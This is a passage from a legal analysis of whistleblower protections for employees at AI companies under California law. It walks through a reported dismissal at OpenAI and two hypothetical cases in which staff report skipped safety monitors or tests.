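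Two of the three had also helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, which was by then the subject of several state investigations. Section 1102.5 covers employees whom the company believes "may disclose" information to the authorities, so evidence that OpenAI wanted to remove likely witnesses would greatly strengthen their case. No such evidence is public, and under *Lawson* they would have to show that this motive probably contributed to OpenAI's decision.

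The researchers warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who works with AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissal as evidence of the dangers of self-policing. The state's Labor Commissioner must consider any "chilling effect" on employees' rights when assessing the civil penalty.

Two months earlier, in a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues had demanded that nobody at OpenAI suffer for protected whistleblowing or "for reporting any unlawful or harmful activities by OpenAI". The word "harmful" goes well beyond section 1102.5, because it would include a reckless test that broke no law.

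The demand does not create a legal right, and neither California nor Delaware signed the letter. The demand could still help an employee in court, because OpenAI cannot claim that it was unaware of the issue. The letter also told the company to preserve records of staff concerns about testing safeguards, which could show when an employee first complained. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats also asked Altman on 31 October to protect whistleblowers. Their letter has no legal force, but members of Congress have proposed a federal law to protect AI whistleblowers.

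### A release without a required safeguard at OpenAI

Suppose the SSC requires OpenAI to run an automated monitor on a new model before releasing it. On launch day an engineer sees that the monitor is off. She emails her manager, gets no reply, and a week later describes the problem on Bonta's reporting page. Three weeks after that, OpenAI fires her for copying the committee's decision to her own laptop.

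Both of her reports went to recipients on the list. She also had reasonable cause for what she wrote, because she had read the decision and could see that nobody had carried it out. If the committee had withdrawn the requirement that morning without telling her, she would have been mistaken but would probably still be protected.

The hard part is finding a statute that the release violated. The release broke the PBC's contract with the Foundation and perhaps the MOU, but an engineer who could point only to these agreements would probably lose. If OpenAI's public statements describe the committee as able to impose safety measures, however, releasing a model in disregard of such a measure could make those statements misleading under the UCL. This would be her best argument, and she could add SB 53 if the monitor was also part of OpenAI's published framework. She could invoke the Supervision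 Act if she had reason to think the Foundation's directors knew and did nothing.

She does not need to have named any of these laws in her email. Writing that OpenAI told the public one thing about the committee and did another would have been enough. Mentioning the public statement would make her case considerably stronger, because it shows that she was concerned about more than a breach of internal procedure.

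OpenAI fired her within 90 days of both reports, so she could claim the presumption of retaliation under section 98.6. OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired any engineer who copied that document. It would probably fail if it had previously only warned others who did the same. Its case would be stronger if the document contained trade secrets, because of the exception in section 1102.5. She would have avoided this dispute by leaving the document at work.

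She would probably win on these facts. If she had written only to the SSC, the outcome would be uncertain, and if she had told only a journalist, she would almost certainly lose.

### A skipped safety test at Anthropic

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic learns that his team skipped a test that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required before staff could use a new model. He reports it to a compliance officer and then to the California attorney general's office, and Anthropic fires him.

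The engineer's report again goes to the right recipients, but he has fewer laws to rely on. He cannot invoke the Supervision Act because there is no charity above Anthropic, and a departure from the company's own policy is not enough by itself. The balancing duty also helps him little, because it binds the board, and a team leader who skips a test has not made a decision for the board. The engineer would need some sign that the directors had ignored the public's interests, such as a message showing they had approved the shortcut solely to meet a revenue target.

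He would have a good claim if the skipped test was also part of the framework that Anthropic publishes under SB 53. He should check this first, because a company can have several safety documents with different contents. The UCL would help him if Anthropic had publicly claimed to have run the test, for example in the report released with the model. A general promise to develop AI responsibly would probably be too vague to count as a false claim.

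Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, federal securities law may also protect an employee who reports a breach, if the employee reasonably believed that the company had misled investors about its testing.

Anthropic's rules would let the engineer tell METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about the skipped test, but this would not give him more protection. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has given METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, apart from certain categories such as model architectures. But METR is not a government agency, and this access does not make its staff his supervisors or colleagues. If Anthropic fired him for telling METR, section 1102.5 would probably not apply.

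The policy itself might still protect him. In the version adopted in October 2024, Anthropic promised staff a way to report non-compliance anonymously and protection from retaliation. If the current version or his contract contains a similar promise, he could argue that it was a term of his employment, though most Californian employees work on terms that let either side end the employment at any time. Without such a promise, and if the test appeared only in internal documents, Anthropic could probably fire him lawfully even if his report was entirely accurate.
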